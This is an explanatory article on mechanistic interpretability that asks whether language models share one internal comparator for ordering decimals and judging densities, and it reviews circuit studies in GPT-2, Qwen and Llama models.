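# Do language models use one internal mechanism to compare decimals, densities and other magnitudes?

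## The two tasks and the hypothesis that links them

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Many of the questions people ask such models require working out which of two quantities is larger. One example is "Is 9.11 greater than 9.8?", and the answer is no, because 9.8 is the same number as 9.80. "Which is denser, ice or ethanol?" also requires a comparison, though it contains no numbers, and the answer is ice. Density is mass per unit of volume, and *From Cognitive Relief to Affective Engagement* (2025), a study of chatbots in physics teaching, gives ice a density of 0.92 grams per cubic centimetre. *Accessible 3D Printed Archimedes System for Accurate and Precise Density Measurements* (2026) reports 0.81 for its ethanol.

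Both questions are magnitude-ordering tasks, meaning the model must decide which of two quantities is larger or smaller. In decimal comparison, the model orders two written decimal numbers, and in density judgement it picks the substance with more mass per unit of volume.

The hypothesis is that a language model does both tasks with one internal mechanism. On this account, the model forms a magnitude code for each item, which is an internal representation of how large the quantity is. A set of components called the comparator then uses the two codes to compute which quantity is larger. Later components, called the answer readout, turn the result into a word such as "No" or "ice". Written decimals and the densities of substances may reach the comparator by quite different routes, but under the hypothesis the comparator is the same. Tasks can also share the magnitude code, or only the readout.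 The rival view is that a model has several separate procedures whose answers merely look alike.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this pair of tasks. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest work. It studies comparisons of lengths and masses with units attached, such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. Sasaki and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, it is the first analysis of the internal mechanism behind such comparisons. Any claim about decimals and densities together is therefore a prediction from experiments on related tasks.

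### Inside the model

A language model receives a number as tokens, the chunks into which a tokenizer cuts text, rather than as a quantity, and different models use different tokenizers. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), 9.11 often becomes the three tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". Comparing only the last tokens gives the wrong order, because 11 is more than 9, and this is one proposed cause of models' well-known errors in comparing decimals. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, mostly takes digits one at a time, as Sasaki and colleagues note, whereas Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, mainly takes groups of up to three digits, with the decimal point as a separate token. Qwen3 models don't receive the "11" in 9.11 as a single token, so an explanation that depends on that token would have to be changed to apply to them.

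The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, using two kinds of components. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons each compute a simple nonlinear function of the stream at a single position and write the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

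*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces a comparison through all of these parts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers at each position. The prompt asked for the maximum of two two-digit whole numbers. One attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the earlier number to the position of the later one. With both sizes now in the same vector, MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 compute which is larger, and a single direction in the residual stream records the outcome for later layers to use. A set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour is called a circuit.

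Linear probes are one of several tools researchers use to find circuits and test claims about them. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from a model's activations, the numbers its components produce as it runs. A probe might read the density of ethanol from the activations at the end of the word "ethanol". Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, stresses that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

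Activation patching tests what information a model uses. The researcher saves activations from a run on one prompt and writes them over the corresponding activations in a run on another. Hindupur and colleagues took activations from a run on 60 and 10 and placed them in a run on 3 and 10. The model then gave 3 as the maximum. If the patch had carried a value, the model would have answered 60, so the patch carried a position, roughly "the earlier of the two". That kind of result isn't specific to whole numbers, and a density comparison could in principle produce a position too. Whether it does, and whether it uses the same activations, is an open question.

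Ablation switches a component off, or fixes it at its average value, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Patching can show that a component is enough to change an answer, and ablation is the natural test of whether the component is necessary. But a model that loses one path may solve the task by another, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the component had no part in the behaviour. For this reason, Hindupur and colleagues claim only sufficiency for most of their components.

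Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. One way to get a vector from decimal comparison is to average the activations over prompts in which the earlier number is larger, then subtract the average over prompts in which the later number is larger. If adding that vector also pushed the model towards "ice" in "ice or ethanol", and towards "ethanol" when the substances were swapped, the effect would have carried over from one task to the other. The vector's length relative to the activations also matters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) traces one artefact in steering results to growth in the norm, or length, of the residual stream, because a vector of fixed length has less effect where the stream is already long.

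### Three forms of density judgement

"Density judgement" covers questions that require very different work before a model can compare anything, and the hypothesis is much more plausible for some of these questions than for others.

In the stated-density form, the prompt supplies the figures: "Ice has a density of 0.92 g/cm³ and ethanol has a density of 0.81 g/cm³. Which is denser?" The model has to read two decimals, keep track of which substance each belongs to, compare them, and answer with a name instead of a number. If the two tasks share a comparator anywhere, it should appear here, so a positive result here would be the least surprising. The question is harder if the prompt gives ice as 920 kg/m³ and leaves ethanol at 0.81 g/cm³, because the model must also account for the scale of each unit.

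The mass-and-volume form adds arithmetic. Suppose sample A has a mass of 460 g and a volume of 500 cm³, and sample B has a mass of 567 g and a volume of 700 cm³. Dividing mass by volume gives 0.92 g/cm³ for A and 0.81 g/cm³ for B, so A is denser, although B is heavier and bigger. A model that went by mass alone would get this wrong. A model could also get it right without computing a density, because cross-multiplication gives the same order (460 × 700 is 322,000, and 567 × 500 is 283,500). The comparator would then be comparing products. When the two volumes are equal, no arithmetic is needed, because the heavier sample is the denser one. An experimenter who wants to know whether the model compares densities has to choose figures that make it possible to tell these methods apart.

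The opening question uses the recall form. It names two substances and gives no figures, so the model has to use information stored in its parameters during training. It might retrieve a number, a rough representation of "fairly dense", or the answer itself, for example from a passage about an ice cube sinking in alcohol. If it retrieves the answer, it doesn't need a comparator.

Timing may also be a problem. Kendiukhov reports that research on GPT models traced factual recall mainly to MLP blocks in the middle layers. The comparison neurons that Hindupur and colleagues found are also in the middle, in layers 14 and 15 of 28. A model runs its layers in a fixed order, so a density recalled only in layer 18 would come too late for a comparator in layer 15, and the model would need another comparator in a later layer. These results come from different models and tasks, so the conflict is only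 a possibility. It doesn't arise if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because once the text contains "ice 0.92, ethanol 0.81", the recall form has become the stated-density form.

### Why one mechanism might serve both

Comparisons of prices, dates, distances and sales figures appear throughout text. The simplest argument for a shared mechanism is that a model has a fixed number of parameters and would use fewer of them if it learned comparison once. Models do reuse mechanisms this way at least sometimes. *A Geometric Calculator*, a case study from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a single addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that serves several tasks with an addition-like structure.

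*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, an unreviewed blog post by divyanshsinghvi, is closer to the present question but much less secure. It reports that the direction in activation space that separates right from wrong orderings was nearly the same for most of the number formats tested, with alignment above 0.85. Alignment was about 0.6 for whole numbers of different lengths, which the post links to a shortcut based on length. This is some sign of sharing across ways of writing numbers, but comparing substances is a further step. The economy argument also has force only if a general comparator is easier to learn than several narrow ones, which is not obvious for a network with billions of parameters.

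The other argument is an analogy with the human brain. In 1983 Meck and Church, working with rats that could transfer a rule from durations to numbers, suggested that one system handles both. In 2003 Walsh, in *A theory of magnitude*, extended the idea to space and proposed that time, space and quantity belong to "a generalized magnitude system". His reason, as *Compatibility between Physical Stimulus Size and Left-right Responses* explains, was that controlling an action successfully requires information about when, where and how much, so a common metric for all of them is useful. The theory predicts that magnitudes of one kind will interfere with judgements about another. *Dissociations and interactions between time, numerosity and space processing* points out that the more radical versions of the shared-system idea also predict that damage to the common mechanism will impair judgements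 of both time and number. This prediction can be tested in a language model by using ablation in place of brain damage.

The analogy is weaker as evidence. Hamamouche and Cordes (2019), in *Number, time, and space are not singularly represented*, reviewed the behavioural and neural findings and concluded that a common system may fit infancy but not the whole life span. Six-month-olds notice when a number, a duration or an area doubles, but not when any of the three changes by a 2:3 ratio, much as we would expect if one system handled them all. Adults, however, reliably tell apart areas in a ratio of 9:10 but numbers only at 8:9, and each ability matures at its own pace. Cona, Wiener and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Organization of Space, Time, and Numbers in the Brain*, pooled 341 brain-imaging experiments. The networks for number and space overlapped by 37%, those for number and time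 by 14%, and those for space and time by 12%.

Even real overlap is hard to interpret, because some of the common regions may respond to any task-relevant stimulus, a possibility that Cona and colleagues consider. The same problem arises in language models. The questions "9.11 or 9.8?" and "ice or ethanol?" both offer two options, so components that pick one of two options would be active in both, even if the model ordered decimals and densities in separate places. Also, Walsh's reason for proposing a common metric was the control of bodily action, and a text model has no body. The human case is therefore more useful for suggesting tests than for predicting their results.

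### Why it might not

There are reasons to doubt that a model uses the same mechanism for both tasks. The inputs differ, and so does the work that precedes the comparison. The model may also have memorised facts that make a comparison unnecessary. These two points apply most strongly when the model has to recall the figures. Even when the prompt supplies every figure, models often have a simpler procedure available than the one the question seems to require.

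Sasaki and colleagues offer the best evidence of this. They asked seven models which of two lengths or masses was larger, then looked for the simplest formula that would predict each model's preference. The most informative pairs are close ones, in which the larger quantity is less than about 1.6 times the smaller. On those pairs, for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the true ratio explained about 2% of the variation in the model's preference. Two crude cues, which side has the bigger numeral and which has the bigger unit, together explained 76%. The models did not behave as though they first put both quantities on a common scale, as a general comparator would seem to need to do. Both of the opening questions are close by this measure, with ratios of roughly 1.08 for the decimals and 1.14 for the densities. However, the study tested only lengths and masses with units, and it does not rule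 out a shared comparator for quantities given in the same unit.

### What a repair would do

The question matters in practice because people try to fix these errors. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) describes a repair aimed at the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" incorrectly in every test that used the model's official chat format. Whether such a repair would also change the model's answers about ice and ethanol depends on what the two tasks share and where the fault lies.

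If the model encodes written decimals wrongly, a repair should improve its judgements of stated densities without changing those of recalled ones. If the fault is in a comparator that both tasks use, repairing it should shift all three forms of density judgement together. The blog post by divyanshsinghvi places the decimal error later, in a readout biased towards "Yes". A correction there might change the answer to "Is ice denser than ethanol?" but not to "Which is denser?", where neither option is "Yes".

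The shift need not be an improvement. A model that follows the length heuristic, which treats the number with more digits as larger, wrongly puts 9.11 above 9.8. Given densities of 0.92 for ice and a rounded 0.8 for ethanol, it happens to rank ice correctly as denser. Training the model to favour the shorter decimal would correct the first answer but make the second wrong. If recalled densities went through the same comparator, and their codes kept some trace of how the numbers are written, this training could also cause errors on questions that contain no digits. A developer who tested the model only on pairs such as 9.8 and 9.11 would miss these errors.

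## What it would mean for two tasks to share a circuit

Any two tasks share some of a model's internal processing because both pass through the same layers. The claim that decimal comparison and density judgement share a circuit therefore means little unless it specifies which parts they share. They could share a representation of magnitude, a mechanism for comparing magnitudes, a mechanism for turning the result into an answer, or general-purpose components that many tasks use. Evidence for one of these can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.

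### What the two tasks could have in common

Two tasks share a magnitude code when the model represents size in the same form for both, so that a component that can read the size of a written 0.92 could also read the density of ice. The form has to match closely because a neuron responds only to particular directions in the residual stream, and a quantity written along some other direction has no effect on it.

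Two tasks share a comparator when, in both, the same components take the codes for two quantities and compute which is larger. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a group of twelve MLP neurons does this computation for whole numbers. Using the same method is not enough, because a model could learn it twice, with one copy in layer 15 for numerals and another in layer 22 for substances. Repairing the copy in layer 15 would then leave the copy in layer 22 unchanged.

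A shared answer readout can be hard to tell apart from a shared comparator. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, long strings containing different numbers of two letters, ending in a cue for "yes" or "no". They identified eight attention heads through which the letter counts affected the answer. They then switched off those heads while the model judged which of two states had more support among sixteen short reports in ordinary English, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed". Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers. Both tasks require judging which of two things is more numerous, so the heads could be a shared comparator. But both tasks also end in yes or no, and heads that only turned an internal tally into one of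 those words could produce the same drop.

General-purpose components do jobs that aren't specific to magnitude. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and should continue with "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 (78%) served both tasks. Many of them copy a word from the prompt into the answer, which a model also has to do to answer "9.11 or 9.8?" and "ice or ethanol?". But Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit other researchers had found for a greater-than task in GPT-2 Small shared essentially no heads with the circuit for the names task.

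### Why the comparator matters most

If the two tasks shared only general-purpose components, we would learn little, because "ice or ethanol?" and "Lima or Quito?" probably share them too. A shared readout is only slightly more informative, since it would result from how the experimenter phrased the questions. It might disappear if one task required a "yes" or "no" answer and the other required a name.

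It is less clear whether sharing the magnitude code should count as sharing a circuit. When the prompt states the densities, sharing the code is almost trivial, because the densities are written decimals. When the model has to recall them, it would be a real discovery that it represents ethanol's density in the same form as a written 0.81, but the discovery would be about memory rather than comparison. Rounding and addition also depend on a number's size, and it would be odd to conclude that rounding and comparing are one mechanism because both start from the same representation of 0.81.

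A shared comparator implies more than any of these. The same neurons can order both kinds of quantity only if both are encoded in a form those neurons respond to, so a shared comparator implies a shared code, at least where the quantities enter it. A shared code doesn't imply a shared comparator. The hypothesis is worth testing at this level because a shared comparator would also have consequences that one couldn't guess from reading the two questions. For example, repairing how the model compares decimals would also affect how it compares recalled densities.

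### The hypothesis as an argument

The hypothesis rests on four premises:

1. Decimal comparison has an identifiable comparator.
2. Density judgement has an identifiable comparator.
3. The two comparators consist of the same components.
4. Those components play the same causal role in both tasks.

If all four are true, the tasks share a comparator. There are good reasons to doubt every one of them.

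The evidence for a decimal comparator comes from whole numbers. Hindupur and colleagues asked only for the maximum, and chose pairs whose leading digits differed, whereas 9.11 and 9.8 both begin with 9. For pairs like that, a model may use only a loose collection of rules, such as the length heuristic or a comparison of the final tokens. The rule that determines the answer may vary from pair to pair, in which case there would be no comparator to find. But a fixed set of neurons would count as a comparator, even if each covered only part of the range, provided that changing them changed the order the model reports and left its representation of the two numbers intact.

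A model might answer a density question by recalling which substance is denser, without comparing the two densities. But 100 substances form 4,950 pairs, most of which must rarely or never appear together in text, so a model that reliably orders unfamiliar pairs can't be recalling every answer. It might still rely on categories. If it has learned that metals are denser than alcohols, it can rank lead above ethanol without comparing their densities. The assumption that the model compares densities is safest for two substances of the same kind, with similar densities, that people seldom mention together.

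Whether two tasks use the same components depends on how finely one divides the model. Each MLP layer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 18,944 neurons, so both tasks could depend on layer 15 without sharing a neuron. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) extracted circuits for ten tasks in five models. The circuits for calculating 2 * 1 + 3 and "two times one plus three" were similar, but the circuit for spelling out the same expression without calculating it was different. This suggests that the operation matters more than the vocabulary, which is some reason to expect a shared circuit for ordering decimals and ordering densities, since they appear to be the same operation.

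The best reason for caution comes from the same study, in which Kisako and colleagues also asked which term comes first in 6 + 2 * 5, a step that any calculation of the whole expression would seem to need. Neither the circuit for that question nor the circuit for the calculation could fully do the other's task. A step that people think two tasks share may therefore not be shared in the model, and working out which quantity is larger could be another such step.

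The same components can do different things in different tasks. In the names task that Merullo and colleagues studied, three "inhibition" heads stop the copying heads from attending to the repeated name, which leaves the other name as the answer. These heads are also active in the colours task, but there they spread their signal over right and wrong colours alike. Replacing their output made the model's preference for the right colour slightly stronger. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does in the names task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. A researcher who looked only at which heads were active before the adjustment would have counted the inhibition heads as shared. A decimal comparator might also be active on "ice or ethanol?" while another part of the model determined the answer. To establish the fourth premise, an experimenter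 has to change the component and show that the answers in both tasks change in the corresponding way.

### A hard case: the numbers 1 to 9

These distinctions matter when interpreting *The Representational Geometry of Number*, in which Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how a model's representation of a number changes with the task. They wrote five sentences for each of several tasks on the numbers 1 to 9, using both digits and words. Some sentences gave a quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples") and some made a comparison ("A number bigger than two is three"). Others involved addition or multiplication, named the number before or after another, or described a number as odd, even or prime.

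Hu and colleagues ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, and recorded the activation vector at the number's own token. For most analyses, they used the layer three quarters of the way through the model. They averaged the vectors over sentences to get nine points for each task, one per number, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They then compared the tasks in three ways.

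Procrustes analysis is a test of shape. The nine vectors from one task form the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$, and the nine from another form the rows of $\mathbf{Y}$. The analysis shifts, turns and uniformly resizes the first set of points until it fits the second as closely as possible. The disparity is the mismatch that remains:

$$M^2 = \min_{s,\,\mathbf{R},\,\mathbf{t}} \left\lVert s\mathbf{X}\mathbf{R} + \mathbf{1}\mathbf{t}^{\top} - \mathbf{Y} \right\rVert_F^2$$

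Here $s$ is the change of size, $\mathbf{R}$ the rotation and $\mathbf{t}$ the shift, which the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, applies to every row. The squared norm adds up the squared distances between matching points, so a disparity of 0 means the two arrangements have exactly the same shape. The disparity between tasks averaged about 0.010. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the numbers, so that the point for 3 might be paired with the point for 8, the disparity rose to between 0.077 and 0.273.

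Subspace overlap depends on where the points lie. Let $\mathbf{v}_{A,1}, \dots, \mathbf{v}_{A,k}$ be the $k$ directions along which the vectors of task A vary most (its principal components). The overlap is the share of the variance in task B that falls along those directions:

$$\text{Overlap}(A \leftarrow B) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{X}_B \mathbf{v}_{A,i})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{X}_B)}$$

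A value of 1 means task B varies entirely within the directions of task A, and 0 means it varies entirely outside them. In Qwen2.5-Math, most pairs of tasks scored below 0.2. The main exception was the pair of naming the next number and naming the previous one, which scored 0.36 to 0.42.

The last measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), tests whether a linear formula can predict one set of vectors from the other. It reduces each task to its main components, $\mathbf{PC}_A$ and $\mathbf{PC}_B$, then looks for weightings $\mathbf{w}$ of those components that make the two tasks correlate as strongly as possible:

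$$\rho_i = \max_{\mathbf{w}_{A,i},\,\mathbf{w}_{B,i}} \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(\mathbf{w}_{A,i}^{\top}\mathbf{PC}_A,\ \mathbf{w}_{B,i}^{\top}\mathbf{PC}_B\right)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbf{w}_{A,i}^{\top}\mathbf{PC}_A\right)\,\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbf{w}_{B,i}^{\top}\mathbf{PC}_B\right)}}$$

After finding the best pair of weightings, the method finds the next best pair uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The score is the average of the $\rho_i$. It was typically 0.80 to 0.90 in Qwen2.5-Math, and lower for the odd/even and prime-number tasks.

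So the shapes match, the locations mostly differ, and a linear formula connects them. An invented example shows how all three can be true. Suppose a model places the numbers 1 to 9 at equal steps along an east–west line in one task and along a north–south line in another. Rotating one line by 90 degrees lays it on the other, so the Procrustes disparity is 0. None of the north–south variation lies along the east–west line, so the overlap is 0. Position on one line perfectly predicts position on the other, so the correlation is 1. Whether the two tasks can be said to share a number code therefore depends on which measure is used.

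Hu and colleagues favour the first description, arguing that the tasks share the relations among the numbers and that the model keeps the tasks in separate subspaces to stop them from interfering. The second description is more useful for deciding whether the tasks share a comparator. A neuron that responds only to east–west position could help to order numbers in the first task but would receive no signal in the second. By the definition given earlier, two tasks with matching shapes and little overlap therefore have similar magnitude codes but do not share one.

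One comparator could still serve both tasks if an earlier component turned the north–south line into an east–west one. An attention head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes this kind of change when it copies the earlier number and writes it along a new direction. A high SVCCA score shows that a suitable linear conversion exists, but not that the model performs it. The score is also hard to judge by itself, because the method picks its weightings after seeing the data and can find strong correlations in noise when there are few points. Hu and colleagues report a shuffled baseline for the Procrustes disparity but not for SVCCA.

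Hu and colleagues studied representations, so their work offers little evidence about the comparator itself. Their comparison sentences already contain the answer, leaving the model nothing to decide when it reaches "three" in "A number bigger than two is three". They changed no activations, so their results are all correlations. The depth they analysed, three quarters of the way through the model, is about layer 21 in a 28-layer Qwen model. That is well after the layers where Hindupur and colleagues found the comparison taking place, although Hu and colleagues say that the middle layers are organised in a similar way.

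People find small numbers easier to tell apart than large ones with the same gap between them, and a model's vectors for small numbers tend to be less alike in a similar way. In Qwen2.5-Math, this pattern appeared in the sentences about bigger numbers but not in those about smaller ones. If the wording of a comparison can change how a model represents numbers this much, "Which is denser?" and "Which is less dense?" might not share a representation either.

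### An addition mechanism that also serves months

Addition is a much clearer case of reuse. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Goodfire case study, examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months.

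The model represents each number as positions on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for example, 14 is at position 4. At the last token of the prompt, the starting month and the number of months to add are available separately just before the MLP of layer 18, and their sum appears just after it.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether plain sums and month questions use the same mechanism by moving activations between them. They took the part of the residual stream that carries the sum in "6 + 8 =" and placed it in a question about months. The model then answered "February", and across many such swaps it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without a swap. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made the model complete an addition prompt with 14, or sometimes 114. Counting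 both kinds of answer, the swap gave the predicted result in over 60% of cases, and it never made the model name a month.

Goodfire also steered the model by using probes it had trained only on addition to rewrite the sum inside questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved towards the new values. For example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 in "What is four months after March?" should change the answer from July to June. Goodfire had to amplify the circles tenfold to get these effects, and for that reason it calls its account "compelling, but incomplete".

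In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, account for most of this layer's effect on addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 16 neurons that passed the same test of importance for months and the 15 that passed it for weekdays are all among these 28.

This is close to the evidence the premises require for comparison. The researchers identified the mechanism in each task, found the same neurons, and showed that changing the sum had corresponding effects. A shared readout can't explain the swaps between sums and months, because one task ends in a number and the other in the name of a month. An experiment on decimals and densities could likewise use one task whose answer is a number and another whose answer is a substance.

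The swaps also helped locate errors. Llama often gets a question wrong when the number of months exceeds twelve. Moving the activations from months questions it answered incorrectly into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, for instance 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Similarly, a model that answers a question about ice and ethanol incorrectly might compare their densities correctly and fail at a later step.

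This finding covers only one model, and it has other limits as a precedent for density. There are only twelve months, and their fixed order appears constantly in any model's training data, while the density of ethanol is a more obscure fact whose number depends on the units. The addition neurons are also poor candidates for a comparator, because comparison needs a code that keeps increasing with size. A circle of period 10 puts 4 and 14 at the same point, which helps with the last digit of a sum but doesn't show which number is larger.

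### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

Questions that state the densities differ from decimal comparison mainly in how they present the numbers. The closest research keeps a calculation fixed and changes its form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For each format, they identified the later-layer MLP neurons that most affected the answer, then kept only the neurons identified in all three formats.

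The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and shrank as less important ones were included, which suggests a common core with format-specific neurons around it. Replacing the shared neurons' activity with average values quickly destroyed performance, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to restore nearly all of the performance when every other late MLP neuron was fixed at its average. Naganna and colleagues left the attention heads and earlier layers untouched, so each format may still have its own route to these neurons. The hypothesis proposes such separate routes into a common core for decimals and densities.

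Naganna and colleagues found problems that a model solved when they were written as code or as word problems but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different one.

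That conclusion is probably too strong. The successful run had the same numbers and therefore the same answer, and in Llama-3-8B a linear probe could already recover that answer more than half the time by layer 19. The transplanted neurons came from layer 16 upwards, so many of them may have carried the finished result. If so, the experiment shows that the model stores an answer in the same late neurons for all three formats, but gives less evidence about how it computes that answer. A similar transplant from decimals to densities would have the same weakness if it only carried over "the earlier item is larger".

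The neurons' roles were less stable than their membership of the shared set. Earlier research had sorted arithmetic neurons into families by what they respond to, such as numbers within some range or results with a particular remainder. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same classification in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Looser measures showed more agreement, averaging 0.75 out of 1 between pairs of formats. Neurons in the shared set can evidently still respond to somewhat different patterns when the format changes, and this is the same difficulty that the fourth premise faces.

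de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found much less sharing when they replaced digits with number words. Across 13 models, median accuracy was 87.4% for sums in digits, 36.4% for the same sums in English words and 6.8% in Italian. The most important units for digits and for English words had an average overlap of just 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the contrast may come from the choice of problems, because Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons only on problems that the models had answered correctly, while de Varda and colleagues included failures.

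Their results for individual problems support that reading. A model almost always got a sum in words wrong when it made little use of its digit units. It did better when it used them heavily, though it still made mistakes. So the same model can use a common set of units for one problem and largely bypass it for the next. If comparison works this way, a model might order some pairs of substances with its decimal comparator and others without it, and an experiment on ice and ethanol alone could be misleading about other pairs.

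## How a model compares two whole numbers

Most of what researchers know about comparison inside language models comes from whole numbers. They have found components that order these numbers in two quite different models. GPT-2 Small turns the comparison directly into a preference for certain number tokens, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first locates the larger number in the prompt. This difference matters for the hypothesis because a model could use the larger number's position, but not a preference for certain number tokens, to answer a question about substances.

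### The year-span circuit in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to valid end years minus the total it gave to invalid ones. If $YY$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of end year $y$, then

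$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

A score of 1 means all the probability falls on later years, and −1 means it all falls on the start year or earlier ones. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 averaged 0.817. Its probabilities jumped just after the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later, probably because wars and pilgrimages seldom last longer than that. The model was therefore combining a comparison with some information about how long such events last.

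To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only one route through the model. They ran a second sentence whose start year ended in 01 and sent its activations along one path, such as the direct path from the layer 10 MLP to the logits. A component that normally raises the logits of years above 32 then raises those of years above 01, including the wrong years from 02 to 32, so a drop in the score shows that the path matters.

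In the resulting circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and write it into the residual stream at the end of the sentence. The MLPs of layers 8 to 11 then do the comparison. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, the one in layer 11 raises the logits of roughly the first fifty of those years, and the one in layer 8 mostly feeds the others. When Hanna and colleagues gave the real sentence to this circuit and the 01 sentence to the rest of the model, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −0.366, meaning the model favoured wrong years.

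The model computes greater-than by adding up the effects of several neurons. A single neuron can't do it because it raises or lowers end years in a fixed pattern. Its activation changes only the strength of that pattern, so it can't move the cutoff from 32 to 41 when the start year changes. Neurons with different patterns can do this together. In layer 10, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons added up to a rough greater-than, and including more made it sharper.

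Merullo and colleagues traced the same task in GPT-2 Medium and also found that the MLPs do most of the comparing. Of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, only four were also in the circuit for naming colours and three in the one for completing sentences with names. The shared attention heads mostly match or copy earlier text. Most of the greater-than circuit therefore isn't a general mechanism for choosing an answer.

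### Comparison or lookup

It is less clear that the GPT-2 circuit uses the size of a number at all. The attention heads pass on the identity of the start year. For a year ending in 32, their output points more strongly towards the token "32" than towards any other token in the vocabulary. The MLPs could hold a table in which the entry for 32 raises the probabilities of 33 to 99. Such a table would work well for years, but it would have no entries for substances such as ethanol, so the model could not use it to compare their densities.

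The vectors that enter the MLPs showed some signs of a magnitude code, since they lie in order of start year when plotted along their two main directions of variation. But removing those directions barely changed the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues also applied LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear probe could read about the year, to the output of the heads. The score fell from 0.817 to 0.647, which they consider a slight drop, and they concede that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally". *Beyond Components* (2025) examined three of the same heads and found several separate directions within them, more than one of which targets the same token. That might explain why removing two directions had so little effect, but not why the model still performed so well after LEACE.

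Tests on other prompts gave mixed results. The year-span circuit alone recovered 88.9% of performance on "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $17YY to $17". Dates and prices therefore seem to share a comparator, which gives the hypothesis some support, although both prompts require a two-digit token after "17". The circuit was also active on "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where it should not have been, and GPT-2 still predicted later years. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have completed correctly, the model used other components and repeated YY. Whether the model used the circuit seems to have depended more on the prompt's form than on its meaning.

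A general bias toward numbers larger than those in the prompt would also raise a model's score on year spans, because the correct continuation is always a larger number. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports this "greater-than bias" in a model that was much more likely to predict numbers above those in the prompt than below them. The bias can't be the whole explanation for GPT-2's score, because GPT-2's cutoff moves with the start year.

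Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied this circuit again with a newer method. Goodfire trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs of GPT-2 Small. The transcoder has 589,824 features, each meant to be easier to interpret than a neuron. Goodfire then traced which features influenced the prediction after "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

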